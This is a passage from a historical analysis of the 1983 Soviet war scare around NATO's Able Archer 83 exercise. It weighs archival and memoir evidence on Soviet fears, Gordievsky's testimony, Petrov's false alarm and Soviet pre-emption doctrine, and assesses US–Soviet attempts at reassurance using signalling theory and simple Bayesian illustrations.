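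Miles quotes this as a sign that Andropov thought Washington understood the risks. He leaves out Andropov's next sentence, "Maybe I am wrong." The National Security Archive prints it and concludes that Andropov thought an attack at least possible. Both readings are defensible, but Miles's is closer to what the passage plainly says. Andropov thought an attack unlikely and knew that he could be mistaken. This also fits his orders to the KGB that spring, since a government may reasonably watch for a disaster it does not expect. However, the conversation is weak evidence about November 1983 because it took place more than two years earlier, before the missile defence speech, the Pacific exercise and the shooting down of flight 007.

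Both camps also cite the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Miles uses them to argue that Soviet policymakers never envisaged an American surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. The National Security Archive quotes Dobrynin's view that none of the general secretaries he served believed an attack could come at any moment, with the "probable exception" of Andropov. Andropov warned Dobrynin privately that Reagan was unpredictable: "You should expect anything from him." If Dobrynin was right on both counts, Andropov was more worried about an attack than the Soviet government as a whole.

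Other officials remembered real anxiety. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on defence industry in the party's Central Committee, called the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and said his department had kept somebody on duty day and night. Sceptics often cite Marshal Akhromeyev's denial that war had seemed imminent, but he told the journalist Don Oberdorfer in 1990 that he had thought the United States might start one. Ustinov, the defence minister, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues in October 1983 that the new American missiles were meant for a "decapitation strike". But Miles reports that when the defence ministers met the next month, they discussed Western superiority at length without suggesting that NATO might strike first. They seem to have feared what the West would be able to do in a few years.

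The fear had also reached the public. KGB officers who gave talks in Ukraine collected the audience's questions, and the first on international affairs was whether a third world war was really possible. The government had caused some of this fear itself. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) quotes Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, a senior Kremlin foreign policy aide, as admitting that "we scared our own people". The National Security Archive, which usually argues that the alarm was real, conceded in an earlier collection of documents that some Soviet leaders may have been "rattling their pots and pans" to stop the missile deployment, though that does not rule out real fear.

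### Whether commanders suspected a trick

Soviet officers had good reason to distrust large exercises, because the Soviet Union had used one as cover for its invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. In a February 1983 directive, the KGB warned that the West might prepare a nuclear attack in the same way, "under the guise of maneuvers, training". The warning was a general precaution, written nine months before Able Archer 83.

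The most useful witness is General Viktor Esin, who worked on SS-20 missiles at the headquarters of the missile forces during the exercise. He recalled that his service received news of the exercise every six or eight hours. He was also confident that Marshal Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, was in the armed forces' protected command post at the height of the exercise. Miles quotes Esin as saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and not planning a nuclear strike. In the National Security Archive's fuller version of the quotation, he adds that "we couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a real strike.

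That qualification supports only a modest version of the claim that some commanders thought the exercise might be cover for an attack. Esin had served in Cuba during the missile crisis of 1962 and thought 1983 less tense. Geli Batenin of the General Staff could not remember a tenser time since the Cuban crisis, though he had not feared imminent war. Andrian Danilevich, who wrote the General Staff's main reference work on strategy, vividly remembered "frightening situations" but no immediate threat. He suspected that the KGB had overstated the tension because it was incompetent in military matters.

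Soviet officers elsewhere had different impressions. Vladlen Smirnoff, then deputy head of intelligence for the Northern Fleet, thought Able Archer was "just a typical exercise". The Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review* recounts that Captain Viktor Tkachenko, on duty in a missile bunker, had heard rumours that the Americans would start a war on the eve of a major Soviet holiday and kept asking himself whether this was a normal exercise. A captain in a bunker knew very little about NATO, so his story is evidence of the mood among missile crews rather than of what leaders in Moscow believed.

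Ustinov raised the subject publicly on 19 November, eight days after the exercise ended. He wrote in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, that NATO's exercises were "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment of armed forces". But the first Pershing IIs were due within days, and in the same article he called for better-equipped Soviet forces. He may have been alarmed, or simply trying to embarrass NATO.

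Colonel L. V. Levadov's article of February 1984 is better evidence because it appeared in *Military Thought*, a confidential General Staff journal not meant for Western readers. He reviewed NATO's training in 1983, including Autumn Forge and Able Archer. He found that NATO had rehearsed limited nuclear war more than before and had in some cases practised conventional attacks after a massive nuclear strike. He wrote that the exercises had been so large and so close to real combat that it was difficult to tell training from preparation for "large-scale aggression".

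However, Levadov attributed this last judgment to "Western military observers". The National Security Archive suggested in 2018 that the phrase was a "fig leaf" that let a Soviet analyst criticise the Soviet military. That is possible, but when the Archive quoted the sentence again in 2025, it replaced the attribution with an ellipsis, which makes Levadov sound more certain than he was. He also opened his article with Ustinov's remark from *Pravda*, so the two men's statements are not independent. His article is good evidence that the General Staff saw realistic exercises as a warning problem, but he wrote it three months after Able Archer and did not report that anyone had misread the exercise at the time.

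Papers from Moscow's allies show less alarm. On 14 September 1983 the East German defence minister, Heinz Hoffmann, told his party leader, Erich Honecker, that the exercise would unfold as in previous years. Miles also found an East German military paper that described the script in advance, including the Warsaw Pact's use of chemical weapons and NATO's five days of limited nuclear use. According to the paper, the nuclear play was "a function of the exercise's objectives" and did not reflect how NATO saw the real world. A Czechoslovak intelligence report written after the exercise covers it in barely a page and correctly lists NATO's aims as practising consultation between governments, testing readiness down the chain of command, and checking whether command posts could launch their missiles.

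Miles notes only in a footnote that the East German paper's title refers to the forthcoming Wintex-Cimex 83, an exercise that NATO held in March. He says the paper covers Able Archer too, because Eastern analysts treated the two as linked. But if Wintex-Cimex 83 was still to come, the paper dates from at least eight months before Able Archer 83 and could not have taken account of the events of that autumn.

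Even a correct description of the exercise does not prove that officers were calm about it. An attacker using an exercise as cover would want the enemy to recognise the exercise, so an officer could know NATO's script in detail and still worry that it was a trick. The East German reassurance that NATO did not intend a real attack is therefore stronger evidence of calm than the accuracy of the script.

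Barrass objects that a surprise American attack would have begun with Pershing IIs, which had not yet arrived, so the General Staff would have attached little significance to the movements of shorter-range missiles and fighter-bombers. But Soviet air commanders did arm some of their squadrons, so somebody in the chain of command thought the situation serious enough to justify it. Jones and Hoffman overstated the evidence when they wrote of aircraft "loaded with nuclear bombs". As Miles objects, the opinion of Perroots's analysts about how the aircraft were equipped does not prove that they carried live nuclear weapons. Officers who thought an attack unlikely could have ordered the known alert as a precaution.

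### Gordievsky as a witness

The claim that the KGB itself raised the alarm during the exercise comes from Gordievsky. His evidence is the urgent "flash" telegram of 8 or 9 November about a non-existent alert at American bases. He concluded from it that Moscow feared American forces "might even have begun the countdown to nuclear war".

Marshal Akhromeyev called Gordievsky's account "self-serving falsifications". He said the General Staff would hardly have told its secrets to a KGB officer, especially one bound for a Western embassy, and that Gordievsky had invented such stories to improve his standing in the West. The first point is convincing, because Gordievsky had no way of knowing what the General Staff thought. But it does not undermine his account of a telegram from KGB headquarters, which he could read without access to the General Staff's secrets.

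Gordievsky's record on other matters is fairly good. He and Christopher Andrew described a speech that Andropov gave to the KGB in May 1981, long before anyone could check it. The text has since turned up in the Ukrainian KGB archive, though it lacks the name RYaN and the reference to cooperation with military intelligence that they had reported. In October 1983 Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German officials that some of his officers abroad had to report on warning signs every two weeks. This matches the directive that Gordievsky smuggled out.

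Mark Kramer suggests that Gordievsky was honestly mistaken. Nuclear exercises naturally produce rumours, and in Kramer's account KGB sources passed these on and Gordievsky mistook a report of them for a judgment by headquarters. This is plausible, since the KGB required its stations to send alarming reports even when they doubted them. But the telegram Gordievsky described went from Moscow to the stations, so if it existed, somebody at headquarters had thought the rumours worth repeating urgently.

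Much of the popular story depends on one man, Gordievsky. It first appeared in Gordon Brook-Shepherd's *The Storm Birds* in 1988, in a chapter without citations that apparently came from Gordievsky's recollections. It returned in two books that Gordievsky wrote or edited with Andrew and in his 1995 autobiography. Miles rightly treats the four books as a single testimony, and historians who count them separately overstate the evidence. The American intercepts of the Soviet alert are independent of Gordievsky, but they do not reveal the alert's purpose.

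Gordievsky's own claims were also more moderate than many retellings. Ben Macintyre's 2018 biography describes the exercise as a terrifying standoff, but in a passage Miles highlights, Gordievsky said it was "not a cause of urgent concern". Even if his account of the telegram is entirely true, it is evidence of alarm at KGB headquarters, and he never claimed to know what Andropov concluded.

### The spy inside NATO

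Rainer Rupp, East Germany's best-placed spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, later said that his handlers contacted him on 9 November to ask whether NATO was preparing a nuclear attack, and that he told them he could see no sign of it. Barrass cites him in arguing that there was no panic in Moscow.

But Jones noticed that in the same interview Rupp recalled hearing that "the Russians are really scared". In 2015 Rupp went further, saying that the Soviets had been "completely convinced" the exercise was cover for a real strike. Barrass thinks this should be taken "with a good pinch of salt". That is sensible, because Rupp betrayed NATO for years, and the more frightened Moscow was, the more his spying looks like a service to peace. But the same caution applies to the statements by Rupp that support Barrass's view.

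The surviving files may share this bias. Mastny points out that the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, shredded many documents in late 1989 but spared some that made its agents look competent or cast them as peacemakers. If the handlers did put the question to Rupp, they may only have been checking, as a cautious intelligence service would, so it is weak evidence that anyone above the service expected an attack.

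### What the Politburo discussed

The sceptics' best evidence concerns the political leadership. The Politburo met on 15 November, four days after the exercise, and dealt only with domestic business, such as choosing members of the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature. On 24 November it concentrated on the economy. In a short discussion of foreign policy, members worried that East German leaders might resent Moscow's improving relations with West Germany. They also decided that Soviet forces should not shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace as flight 007 had. Miles, who takes these details from Kramer, finds it hard to believe that the same men had recently been expecting a nuclear attack.

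Jones and the National Security Archive reply that the important conversations took place elsewhere. Andropov was in hospital and called ministers and generals to his bedside, according to the biographer Roy Medvedev. Ogarkov later said that Andropov had been "fully engaged" in leading the country and its armed forces. Bedside conversations might leave no minutes.

Miles has two good answers. Andropov's security staff recalled no emergency visits during the exercise. The Politburo could also meet in a crisis without him, as it did on 2 September, the day after flight 007 was shot down, when Konstantin Chernenko chaired an emergency session in his place. It would be odd for the Politburo to meet urgently over an airliner but not over a possible nuclear attack. The argument is weaker if only a few men suspected an attack, and only for a day or two, or if the military reported the alert as a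 routine precaution.

Many former officials have denied that the leadership feared an attack. Georgii Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, said twice that Able Archer had never come to his attention. Mikhail Gorbachev, a Politburo member close to Andropov, told Garthoff the same. Anatolii Chernyaev, who later advised Gorbachev on foreign policy, said, "We can rule out that there was real fear of a nuclear attack." Russian memoirs of the period discuss flight 007 at length but do not mention Able Archer.

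These witnesses had their own interests to protect, since few generals would want to admit that a routine exercise had frightened them, or that a traitor had been right about it. Many of the interviews date from the making of a television documentary about the scare in 2007, 24 years after the events. Gorbachev was mainly responsible for the economy in 1983, so the military might not have told him about a secret alert. Andropov and Ustinov, whose testimony would matter most, both died in 1984.

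The name of the exercise also caused confusion. Akhromeyev told Oberdorfer that he did not remember Able Archer 83 but had considered Autumn Forge and Reforger the most dangerous NATO exercises. An honest officer who knew the whole series as Autumn Forge could therefore say that he had never heard of Able Archer. Kornienko's denial is similarly narrow. A former colleague said that Kornienko once showed him a KGB paper reporting that the United States had prepared for a first strike and might use it against Soviet command centres. But confusion over the name does not explain why no memoirist describes a week in which the leadership expected nuclear war, which people would probably remember even if they did not know what the exercise was called.

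Jones cites the President's board for the opposite view. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried by Able Archer, but it was less certain that they feared an attack under cover of the exercise. It wrote that "military leaders may have been seriously concerned" about one and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. This supports the claim about commanders but does not establish that the Politburo expected an attack. Barrass, who dealt with the British intelligence at the time, is confident that Andropov and Ustinov did not expect one.

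### The false alarm of 26 September

Six weeks before Able Archer 83, a Soviet computer wrongly reported an American missile attack. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, screens in a bunker near Moscow showed one missile heading for the Soviet Union, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, an engineer in the air defence forces, decided that the alarm was false.

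Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The Oko satellite system was about a year old, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had picked up nothing. He was right, and the alarm had been caused by sunlight on high clouds. His superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to keep the duty log.

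The General Staff accepted Petrov's judgment at once, although the system gave at most 25 minutes' warning. Miles thinks this suggests that Soviet commanders did not seriously expect a surprise attack. If they had constantly feared one, he argues, confirmation bias would have made them challenge Petrov.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many missiles the computers showed. In the usual account there were only five, though Miles writes of a "mass launch". An officer who expected an attack had almost as much reason to reject a warning of five missiles as one who did not. To illustrate with invented numbers, officers who expected an attack might dismiss such a warning 80 per cent of the time, and those who did not might dismiss it 95 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 80/95, or 0.84, so a dismissal would lower the odds that the officers expected an attack by only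 about a sixth. For a warning of hundreds of missiles, the figures might be 20 and 80 per cent, and a dismissal would lower the odds by three-quarters.

The incident supports Miles's inference, but less strongly than he claims. It is good evidence that Soviet officers did not follow a machine blindly. But it involved only a few specialists for a few minutes, and nobody had to consult Andropov, so it doesn't show what he believed. Soviet leaders could have been relaxed about a faulty satellite in September and still have expected the Americans to attack under cover of an exercise in November.

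Torigian thinks the false alarm from Petrov's computers may reveal more about stability in a crisis than Able Archer does. He compares the tension of 1983 to kindling and asks how powerful a match the exercise was. NATO held it every year, and Warsaw Pact officers knew roughly what would happen. The fact that it did not start a war is therefore weak evidence of what a sharper shock might have done. The false alarm was such a shock, though Torigian adds that the details of the incident remain controversial.

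### Striking first

Soviet military doctrine gave pre-emption an important place. In November 2025 the National Security Archive first published *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of Nuclear Initiation*, a paper by the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis based on secret Warsaw Pact writings. The paper found that Soviet planners believed the side that delivered the first massed strike could gain a war-winning advantage, and that this gave them "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale". Pershing II added to the incentive because its short flight time left Moscow less chance to respond once NATO had fired.

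Former Soviet officers have described the same preference. Maloney (2015), in *Dangerously Straining the System*, cites a 2005 interview in which General Matvei Burlakov, a former commander of Soviet forces in Germany, said the plan was to strike pre-emptively when tension first rose in a crisis, and to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had publicly promised never to use them first, but Burlakov dismissed this: "Gromyko may have said one thing, but the military had other ideas." General Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff recalled that in the exercise Zapad 83 Soviet forces had practised a pre-emptive offensive to disrupt an attack the enemy had already decided on.

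Witnesses disagree about Soviet war plans. Vitalii Tsygichko, an analyst for the General Staff, described a plan to launch missiles once an American attack was under way. The staff updated it every six months. The two plans may have existed side by side, since armed forces prepare for more than one kind of war.

None of this is evidence that anybody proposed a first strike in November 1983. Varennikov's scenario began with "reliable data" that the enemy's leaders had decided to attack, and there is no sign that Moscow thought it had such data. Only the political leadership could order a pre-emptive strike, and the evidence that it expected an attack is weak. The board concluded that some Soviet forces were preparing "to preempt or counterattack" a NATO strike, but arming aircraft would serve either purpose. Soviet doctrine is more useful for judging how dangerous a mistake would have been.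 If the men around Andropov had become convinced that NATO was about to fire, their generals would probably have advised them to fire first.

### Closed files and a new book

The same CIA paper contains a half-page on the war scare, most of it blacked out. It says "We do not know" how far parts of the Soviet security establishment created or used the scare for their own purposes, and how far it reflected a real fear of imminent war. The CIA had secret sources that historians still lack. Russia has never generally opened the KGB's central archive, and the relevant files of the Soviet General Staff are also closed.

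The American record has also become harder to consult. In 2025 it emerged that the State Department had removed 15 pages on Able Archer 83 from the online edition of its official history. The National Security Archive had sued the CIA for the original of Perroots's memorandum, which the history had printed in 2021. After the Archive lost on appeal in 2024, the department republished the volume with the whole appendix removed and did not announce the change. The courts had ruled only on whether the CIA must release the original, and had not asked anyone to withdraw the printed text. Tom Blanton, the Archive's director, compared the removal to Soviet censors cutting pages out of library books with razor blades. According to the *Washington Post*, it was the first known case of the department deleting documents it had declassified and published in the series.

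Two of the three main documents in the deleted pages support the sceptics' case. In one, the CIA officials who answered Perroots defended their earlier judgments. In the other, McFarlane recalled that Reagan had seen the reports of Soviet fear as part of a propaganda campaign. The deletion is therefore not proof that the pages hid something frightening. Copies survive, so historians have lost little, but readers who rely on the official edition would not know that anything is missing.

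Jones expects that further releases may show the odds of war to have been "even more frightening than we now know". Barrass, who studied the subject while on the Joint Intelligence Committee, very much doubts it. He says in a letter that the main British report would not help Jones's case. Miles cites the letter as evidence that the report is even calmer than the American board's, which is more than Barrass wrote. The report is still secret, so nobody outside government can check either claim.

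In *The Six Minute War*, Dobbs (2026), a journalist who covered the collapse of Soviet communism from Moscow, reconstructs the crisis of 1983 and the role of computers in it as a continuous narrative. Lewis admires the storytelling in his review but notes that Dobbs does little more than dismiss the sceptics in passing. He also warns that nobody experienced these events in the order Dobbs tells them. A chronological account makes the danger look clear from the start, but Americans learned of the Soviet alert piece by piece, over years.

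Lewis suspects that there was a war scare, but only on the Soviet side. He compares it with the autumn of 2022, when the Biden administration feared that Russia might use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and some officials reportedly put the odds at 50–50. Russia did not use them, and outsiders still cannot tell whether it came close or Washington panicked. The fear in Washington was real either way. Similarly, Soviet officers may have feared an attack in 1983 even though NATO was not planning one.

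## Which attempts at reassurance were made, and why did they fail?

NATO had no plan to attack the Soviet Union, and American leaders had said so repeatedly before Able Archer 83. Soviet leaders had assured Washington just as often that they wanted peace. Nearly all of these messages, sent by letter or through envoys and ambassadors, reached the other government's leaders. The fear persisted because a government planning a war could have sent most of the same messages.

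### How an act can change a rival's mind

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1970 that governments judge one another by signals and indices. Signals are statements or gestures with an agreed meaning, which honest and dishonest governments can make equally well. Indices are things that an observer thinks a government cannot easily fake, because they are tied to its real strength or intentions. Andrew Kydd, who later applied game theory to trust between states, asked how large a concession must be to convince a rival. The rival learns nothing from a concession so small that an aggressor would make it too, but if the concession is too large, even a peaceful state will not dare to make it, in case the rival takes advantage.

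Bayes' rule applies to signs of peace as well as to warning signs. How much a step changes a rival's belief depends on how much more likely a peaceful government is to take it than a hostile one. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a Soviet leader thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Washington is peaceful.

| American step | Chance if peaceful | Chance if hostile | His belief afterwards |
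|---|---|---|---|
| A speech promising peace | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 72% |
| A costly act, such as scrapping missiles | 0.9 | 0.1 | about 95% |
| A costly act that he never notices | – | – | 70% |

Threatening acts change his belief in the same way. Suppose that after the speech American bombers fly at the Soviet border, and he thinks a hostile government is twice as likely to do this as a peaceful one. His belief that the government is peaceful falls from 72 to about 57 per cent. It would take six more speeches to bring it back to 72, and only if each one gave him new evidence, which repeating a promise does not do.

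An attempt at reassurance can therefore work only if the other side notices it and understands what it means, a government planning an attack would be unlikely to make it, and word of it reaches the people who would decide on war.

### Letters to Brezhnev and a meeting with Andropov

Soon after the Soviet Communist Party's congress in early 1981, Brezhnev wrote to Reagan about preserving peace and, with it, "the right to life" (*Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Reagan*). That spring Reagan, who was recovering from being shot, wrote to him by hand. The Moscow Times' *Reagan's Lost Letter to Brezhnev* describes four heartfelt pages in which the president asked whether they could work together to reduce tension. Reagan also ended Carter's embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union. This was a real concession, but he had promised it to American farmers, so Brezhnev could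 learn little from it about Reagan's intentions.

Brezhnev replied in May, and the *New York Times* printed his letter in November, according to a file catalogued by History Commons. In *President Reagan's Response*, dated 17 November, Reagan (1981) told Brezhnev that they had profoundly different ideas of what was causing the tension. He rejected Brezhnev's claim that Soviet actions in other parts of the world must have no bearing on relations with Washington. Reagan wanted to judge Soviet intentions by Moscow's actions there, which Brezhnev did not accept as a fair measure.

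Brezhnev's death a year later gave both sides a chance to start again. Reagan offered condolences and expressed a "strong desire" for better relations in *Letter to Vasiliy V. Kuznetsov, First Deputy Chairman of the Presidium*, which the White House released. He sent Vice President George Bush and Secretary of State George Shultz to the funeral, where they met Andropov on 15 November 1982. As Miles recounts, Andropov complained that the two countries had carelessly squandered almost their entire stock of stability. He asked for an "active and businesslike dialogue" and said catastrophe was inevitable unless leaders in both capitals behaved as "sober-minded and normal people".

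Andropov probably meant what he told his American visitors at Brezhnev's funeral. Miles found the papers that Soviet officials had prepared for the meeting, which described a better relationship with the Reagan administration as both desirable and entirely possible. Because these papers were not written to impress Americans, they are better evidence of Soviet intentions than anything Andropov said aloud. But his visitors could not see them, and any new leader might have said the same things at a funeral.

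### A secret visit to the White House

On 12 February 1983 a snowstorm kept the Reagans in Washington, and they invited Shultz and his wife to dinner. In his memoirs, quoted in Foreign Relations of the United States, Shultz wrote that he realised that evening that Reagan was much more willing to deal with Moscow than he had believed. He thought Reagan's staff, the Defense Department, the CIA director and the president's past rhetoric were holding him back. Shultz offered to bring in Ambassador Dobrynin for a private talk. Reagan agreed, provided that it stayed secret, and said he would tell Dobrynin that "if Andropov is willing to do business, so am I". William Clark, the national security adviser, argued against the meeting.

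Three days later a White House car brought Dobrynin in through the little-watched East Gate. Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, recorded that they talked for two hours, sometimes "pretty nose to nose". He told Dobrynin that he wanted Shultz to be a direct channel to Andropov, bypassing the bureaucracy. Dobrynin told Shultz afterwards that it could be a historic moment. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1983) records that Shultz summarised the conversation for Dobrynin that evening and invited his comments. This reduced the risk that Moscow would receive a garbled version.

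The talk had one concrete result. Reagan asked the Soviet government to let two families of Pentecostal Christians emigrate, who had been living in the American embassy in Moscow since 1978. By July the Soviets had let them go, and Reagan kept his word not to boast about it. Each side learned that the other could keep a quiet bargain. But a government preparing for war could also have released them, so the gesture was hardly evidence of whether Moscow was planning a nuclear attack.

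Secrecy also made the meeting with Dobrynin less convincing, because it did Reagan no political harm at home. If he had received Dobrynin openly, he would have angered some of his own supporters, and Soviet leaders might have taken that as a sign that he was serious. Three weeks later he publicly called the Soviet Union an evil empire, and Andropov had to decide whether to believe what Reagan said in private or what he said in public. The British ambassador in Washington, Nicholas Henderson, had seen the difficulty as early as August 1981. In a letter that Miles quotes, he doubted that the Soviet authorities could have "any very clear idea of what the Reaganauts are up to".

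The Shultz channel stayed open. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a White House review later in 1983 records about ten meetings with Dobrynin since February. In January, according to Burt's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Shultz had told Dobrynin that confidence-building measures, such as giving notice of military activities, were less important than the arms talks but could bring results relatively early. An agreement of this kind might have helped that November, but the measures remained a minor item.

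### Andropov's warning to Harriman

On 2 June 1983 Andropov received Averell Harriman, the wartime ambassador, who was now 91. Reading from a prepared statement, Andropov said that both peoples shared a common foe, the threat of a war that might start not through evil intent but "through miscalculation". He said that awareness of this danger should make leaders on both sides show restraint, but that he saw none in the Reagan administration, which might be moving toward a dangerous "red line". Harriman's full record of the meeting is in *Andropov (5)*, a folder from Jack Matlock's White House files at the Reagan Library.

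Harriman asked several times for something to take home, such as a message or a step that would help Americans who wanted better relations. Andropov first said he would think it over. When Harriman and his wife pressed him, he asked somewhat heatedly whether they expected unilateral concessions, and complained that Washington had lately not even answered Soviet approaches. He eventually authorised Harriman to tell the press that he was ready to look for joint initiatives. The State Department noticed that he had avoided specifics.

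McFarlane later wondered why Moscow had never raised its fears through diplomatic channels. Andropov came close to doing so when he spoke to Harriman, but he did not say that he feared a surprise attack or that NATO's exercises worried him, and he gave the Americans nothing they could act on. He also mixed his warning with an attack on the administration, saying that "we can simply have no confidence" in it. He could have said the same things if he had not been afraid and had only wanted to keep American missiles out of Europe.

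The message reached senior officials. The Harrimans briefed Bush and Shultz separately on 14 June, and three days later the State Department cabled the full record to its embassies in Moscow and the NATO capitals. But the White House staff had already reacted to the public version. When an American television interviewer asked Harriman what seriously concerned Andropov, he named the normalisation of relations, according to The Press' *Andropov wants old intimacy* (1983). On 9 June, John Lenczowski of the National Security Council staff dismissed the meeting as "yet another salvo" in a Soviet peace offensive. He drafted a memorandum for Clark to send to Reagan, which said that such declarations were meant, as always, to deceive the free world, and did not mention miscalculation.

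Lenczowski proposed that Reagan publicly explain what "peaceful coexistence" meant in Soviet usage. He attached the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* entry on the term, written by an adviser to Andropov, and summarized it as a struggle between capitalism and socialism by every means except overt military attack. He was right that this did not mean a promise to live and let live. But the definition ruled out war, and Soviet writers used it among themselves, so it was mildly reassuring about nuclear attack. Lenczowski treated it only as proof of deceit. He saw friendly Soviet words as part of the threat, so more of them could not have changed his mind.

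### The letters of summer 1983

Some of the messages that year were plainly meant for the public. In April the Soviet government released Andropov's friendly reply to Samantha Smith, an American schoolgirl who had asked him whether he was going to start a war. *Soviet leader Yuri Andropov writes letter to U.S. fifth-grader Samantha Smith* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009) recounts that he invited her to visit. Miles notes that Andropov saw a chance for good publicity.

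On 17 June Reagan wrote to congratulate Andropov on becoming head of state and said he hoped they could promote peace by reducing arms and giving up "force and threats of force" (Reagan, 1983). The White House released the letter to the press the next day. Reagan wrote to him again on 11 July (Reagan, 1983, *Letter From President Reagan to Soviet General Secretary Andropov*).

Andropov made the most substantial offer of the summer on 27 August. In *Correspondence Addressed to President Reagan From General Secretary Andropov* (Andropov, 1983), he said that Moscow was willing to eliminate some of its medium-range missiles in the European part of the country, including the SS-20s in excess of the combined number of British and French missiles. Destroying them would also settle what happened to the missiles, a point American negotiators had repeatedly stressed because Moscow could have moved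 such mobile missiles elsewhere and brought them back. The offer was more than rhetoric, because an aggressor would not lightly scrap modern weapons.

However, the offer depended on an overall agreement in which the United States gave up its new missiles in Europe while Moscow kept as many missiles as Britain and France had. A Soviet government that wanted to separate Western Europe from the United States would have welcomed that outcome. If Andropov had first scrapped even a few SS-20s without conditions, Washington would have found the offer much harder to dismiss. But he had told Harriman that he would not make unilateral concessions, and Reagan was no more willing to delay the Pershings.

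Five days after Andropov signed the letter, a Soviet fighter shot down flight 007. Andropov's declaration of 28 September, which the Soviet press carried the next day, ended any hope the letters had raised. It was also a sign that further American assurances would do little to persuade Soviet leaders. If those leaders by then saw only a 20 per cent chance that American intentions were peaceful, the speech in the example above would have raised their estimate to 22 per cent. Even the costly act would have raised it only to about 69 per cent, slightly below where the more trusting leader began.

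### The leaders who did not take part

If McFarlane's account is true, the United States took one measure specifically to make Able Archer 83 less frightening. He described it to Don Oberdorfer in an interview from 1989 or 1990, which Jones published. Colleagues had worried, because of reports of Russian anxiety, that running such an exercise with the real leaders taking part could alarm Moscow. McFarlane said that he and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had agreed that there should be "some very obvious missing players". He said that Reagan, Bush, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and one of the American commanders in Europe stayed out.

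Oberdorfer also interviewed Weinberger, who did not remember this and said that McFarlane's memory "exceeds mine in many instances". Pedlow, the NATO historian, denies that national leaders were ever meant to take part. Miles writes that the National Security Council ordered the withdrawal, but he cites only McFarlane's interview.

Some circumstantial evidence supports McFarlane. After the Wintex-Cimex exercise in March 1983, Weinberger's representatives complained that too few senior people in Washington had taken part. They wanted "higher level players" in future, and Jones says they were already thinking of the autumn. Somebody may well have suggested that the president take part. In November, moreover, a deputy played NATO's supreme commander, though this may have been normal practice.

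Other evidence counts against McFarlane's account. A small team answered messages on behalf of the Joint Chiefs, so they were not wholly absent. Reagan left Washington on 8 November for Japan and South Korea and addressed the Japanese parliament on the day the exercise ended, so he could hardly have played a full part anyway. McFarlane himself had said in 1988 that Reagan thought Soviet fears should be ignored, which fits poorly with changing an exercise to calm them. No document from the time mentions the change. In December 1983 Colin Powell, then Weinberger's military assistant, warned in writing that a coming nuclear exercise, Night Train 84, might look like "an intent for use of nuclear weapons", but Jones has found no such memorandum about Able Archer 83.

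McFarlane and Pedlow could both be right if officials in Washington considered a role for Reagan and dropped it before they told NATO. In that case the headquarters files would contain nothing about it, and East Germany's spy there, Rainer Rupp, would have had nothing to report.

Reagan's absence could have reassured Moscow only if Soviet officials had expected him to take part, and there is no evidence that they knew of a plan to include him. Warsaw Pact officers had watched earlier Able Archers, and if national leaders had not taken part in those, an exercise without them in 1983 would have looked normal. The Czechoslovak report, which listed consultation between governments among NATO's aims, contains no hint that anyone important was missing. Neither Miles nor McFarlane mentions anyone explaining the change to the Soviet embassy, though Shultz had a channel to Dobrynin for this kind of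 message.

Even a well-informed Soviet analyst might not have found the leaders' withdrawal from the exercise reassuring, because if NATO had been using it to hide an attack, its leaders would have been too busy with the real decision to take part. On 5 November, two days before the exercise, the KGB asked its London station to watch for consultations between the American government and British leaders. It was looking for signs of real decisions, and a leader's absence from the exercise could not rule those out.

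The leaders' public engagements were better evidence that no attack was planned. A president about to start a nuclear war would probably not cross the Pacific for a week of state visits, and Margaret Thatcher would probably not spend two days in Bonn, within reach of Soviet missiles. These trips were indices in Jervis's sense, and they were more believable because nobody had arranged them to reassure Moscow. Anyone could follow them in the newspapers.

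The table applies the three tests to the main attempts.

| Attempt | Did the other side notice it? | Would an aggressor have avoided it? | Did it reach those who decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan's letter to Brezhnev, spring 1981 | Yes | No | Yes; Brezhnev replied |
| Andropov's meeting with Bush and Shultz, November 1982 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reagan's talk with Dobrynin, February 1983 | Yes | No | Very probably, through Dobrynin |
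| Andropov's warning to Harriman, June 1983 | Yes, but some took it for propaganda | No | Bush and Shultz, yes; Reagan, uncertain |
| Reagan's letters to Andropov, June and July 1983 | Yes | No | Very probably |
| Andropov's missile offer, August 1983 | Yes | Only in part, because of its conditions | Very probably |
| Leaders' absence from Able Archer 83 | Probably not | Probably not | No evidence |

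Most of the attempts failed the second test because an aggressor could have sent the same messages just as easily. Better translation, faster cables or a summit would not have changed that.

### The case for firmness

Many of Reagan's advisers would have denied that this was a failure, because reassuring Moscow was not their main aim. State Department historians list three goals on which Reagan and his advisers agreed, all of which required pressure. They wanted to make Moscow stop arming Cuba and Nicaragua, to get Cuban forces out of Angola, and to restrain Syria in Lebanon. According to a joint American assessment from November 1983, quoted by the National Security Archive, the nuclear balance was probably adequate to deter an attack on the United States or Europe, and the most likely danger was that the Soviets would exploit crises in friendly or client states in the Third World. Officials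 who held this view were worried about Soviet boldness rather than Soviet fear.

They also had a sound argument that letting Moscow worry was safer than delaying the Pershings to calm it. A delay in response to signs of Soviet fear would have taught Soviet leaders that looking frightened won concessions, giving them reason to do it again. West European governments that had defended the missiles at home would have felt betrayed.

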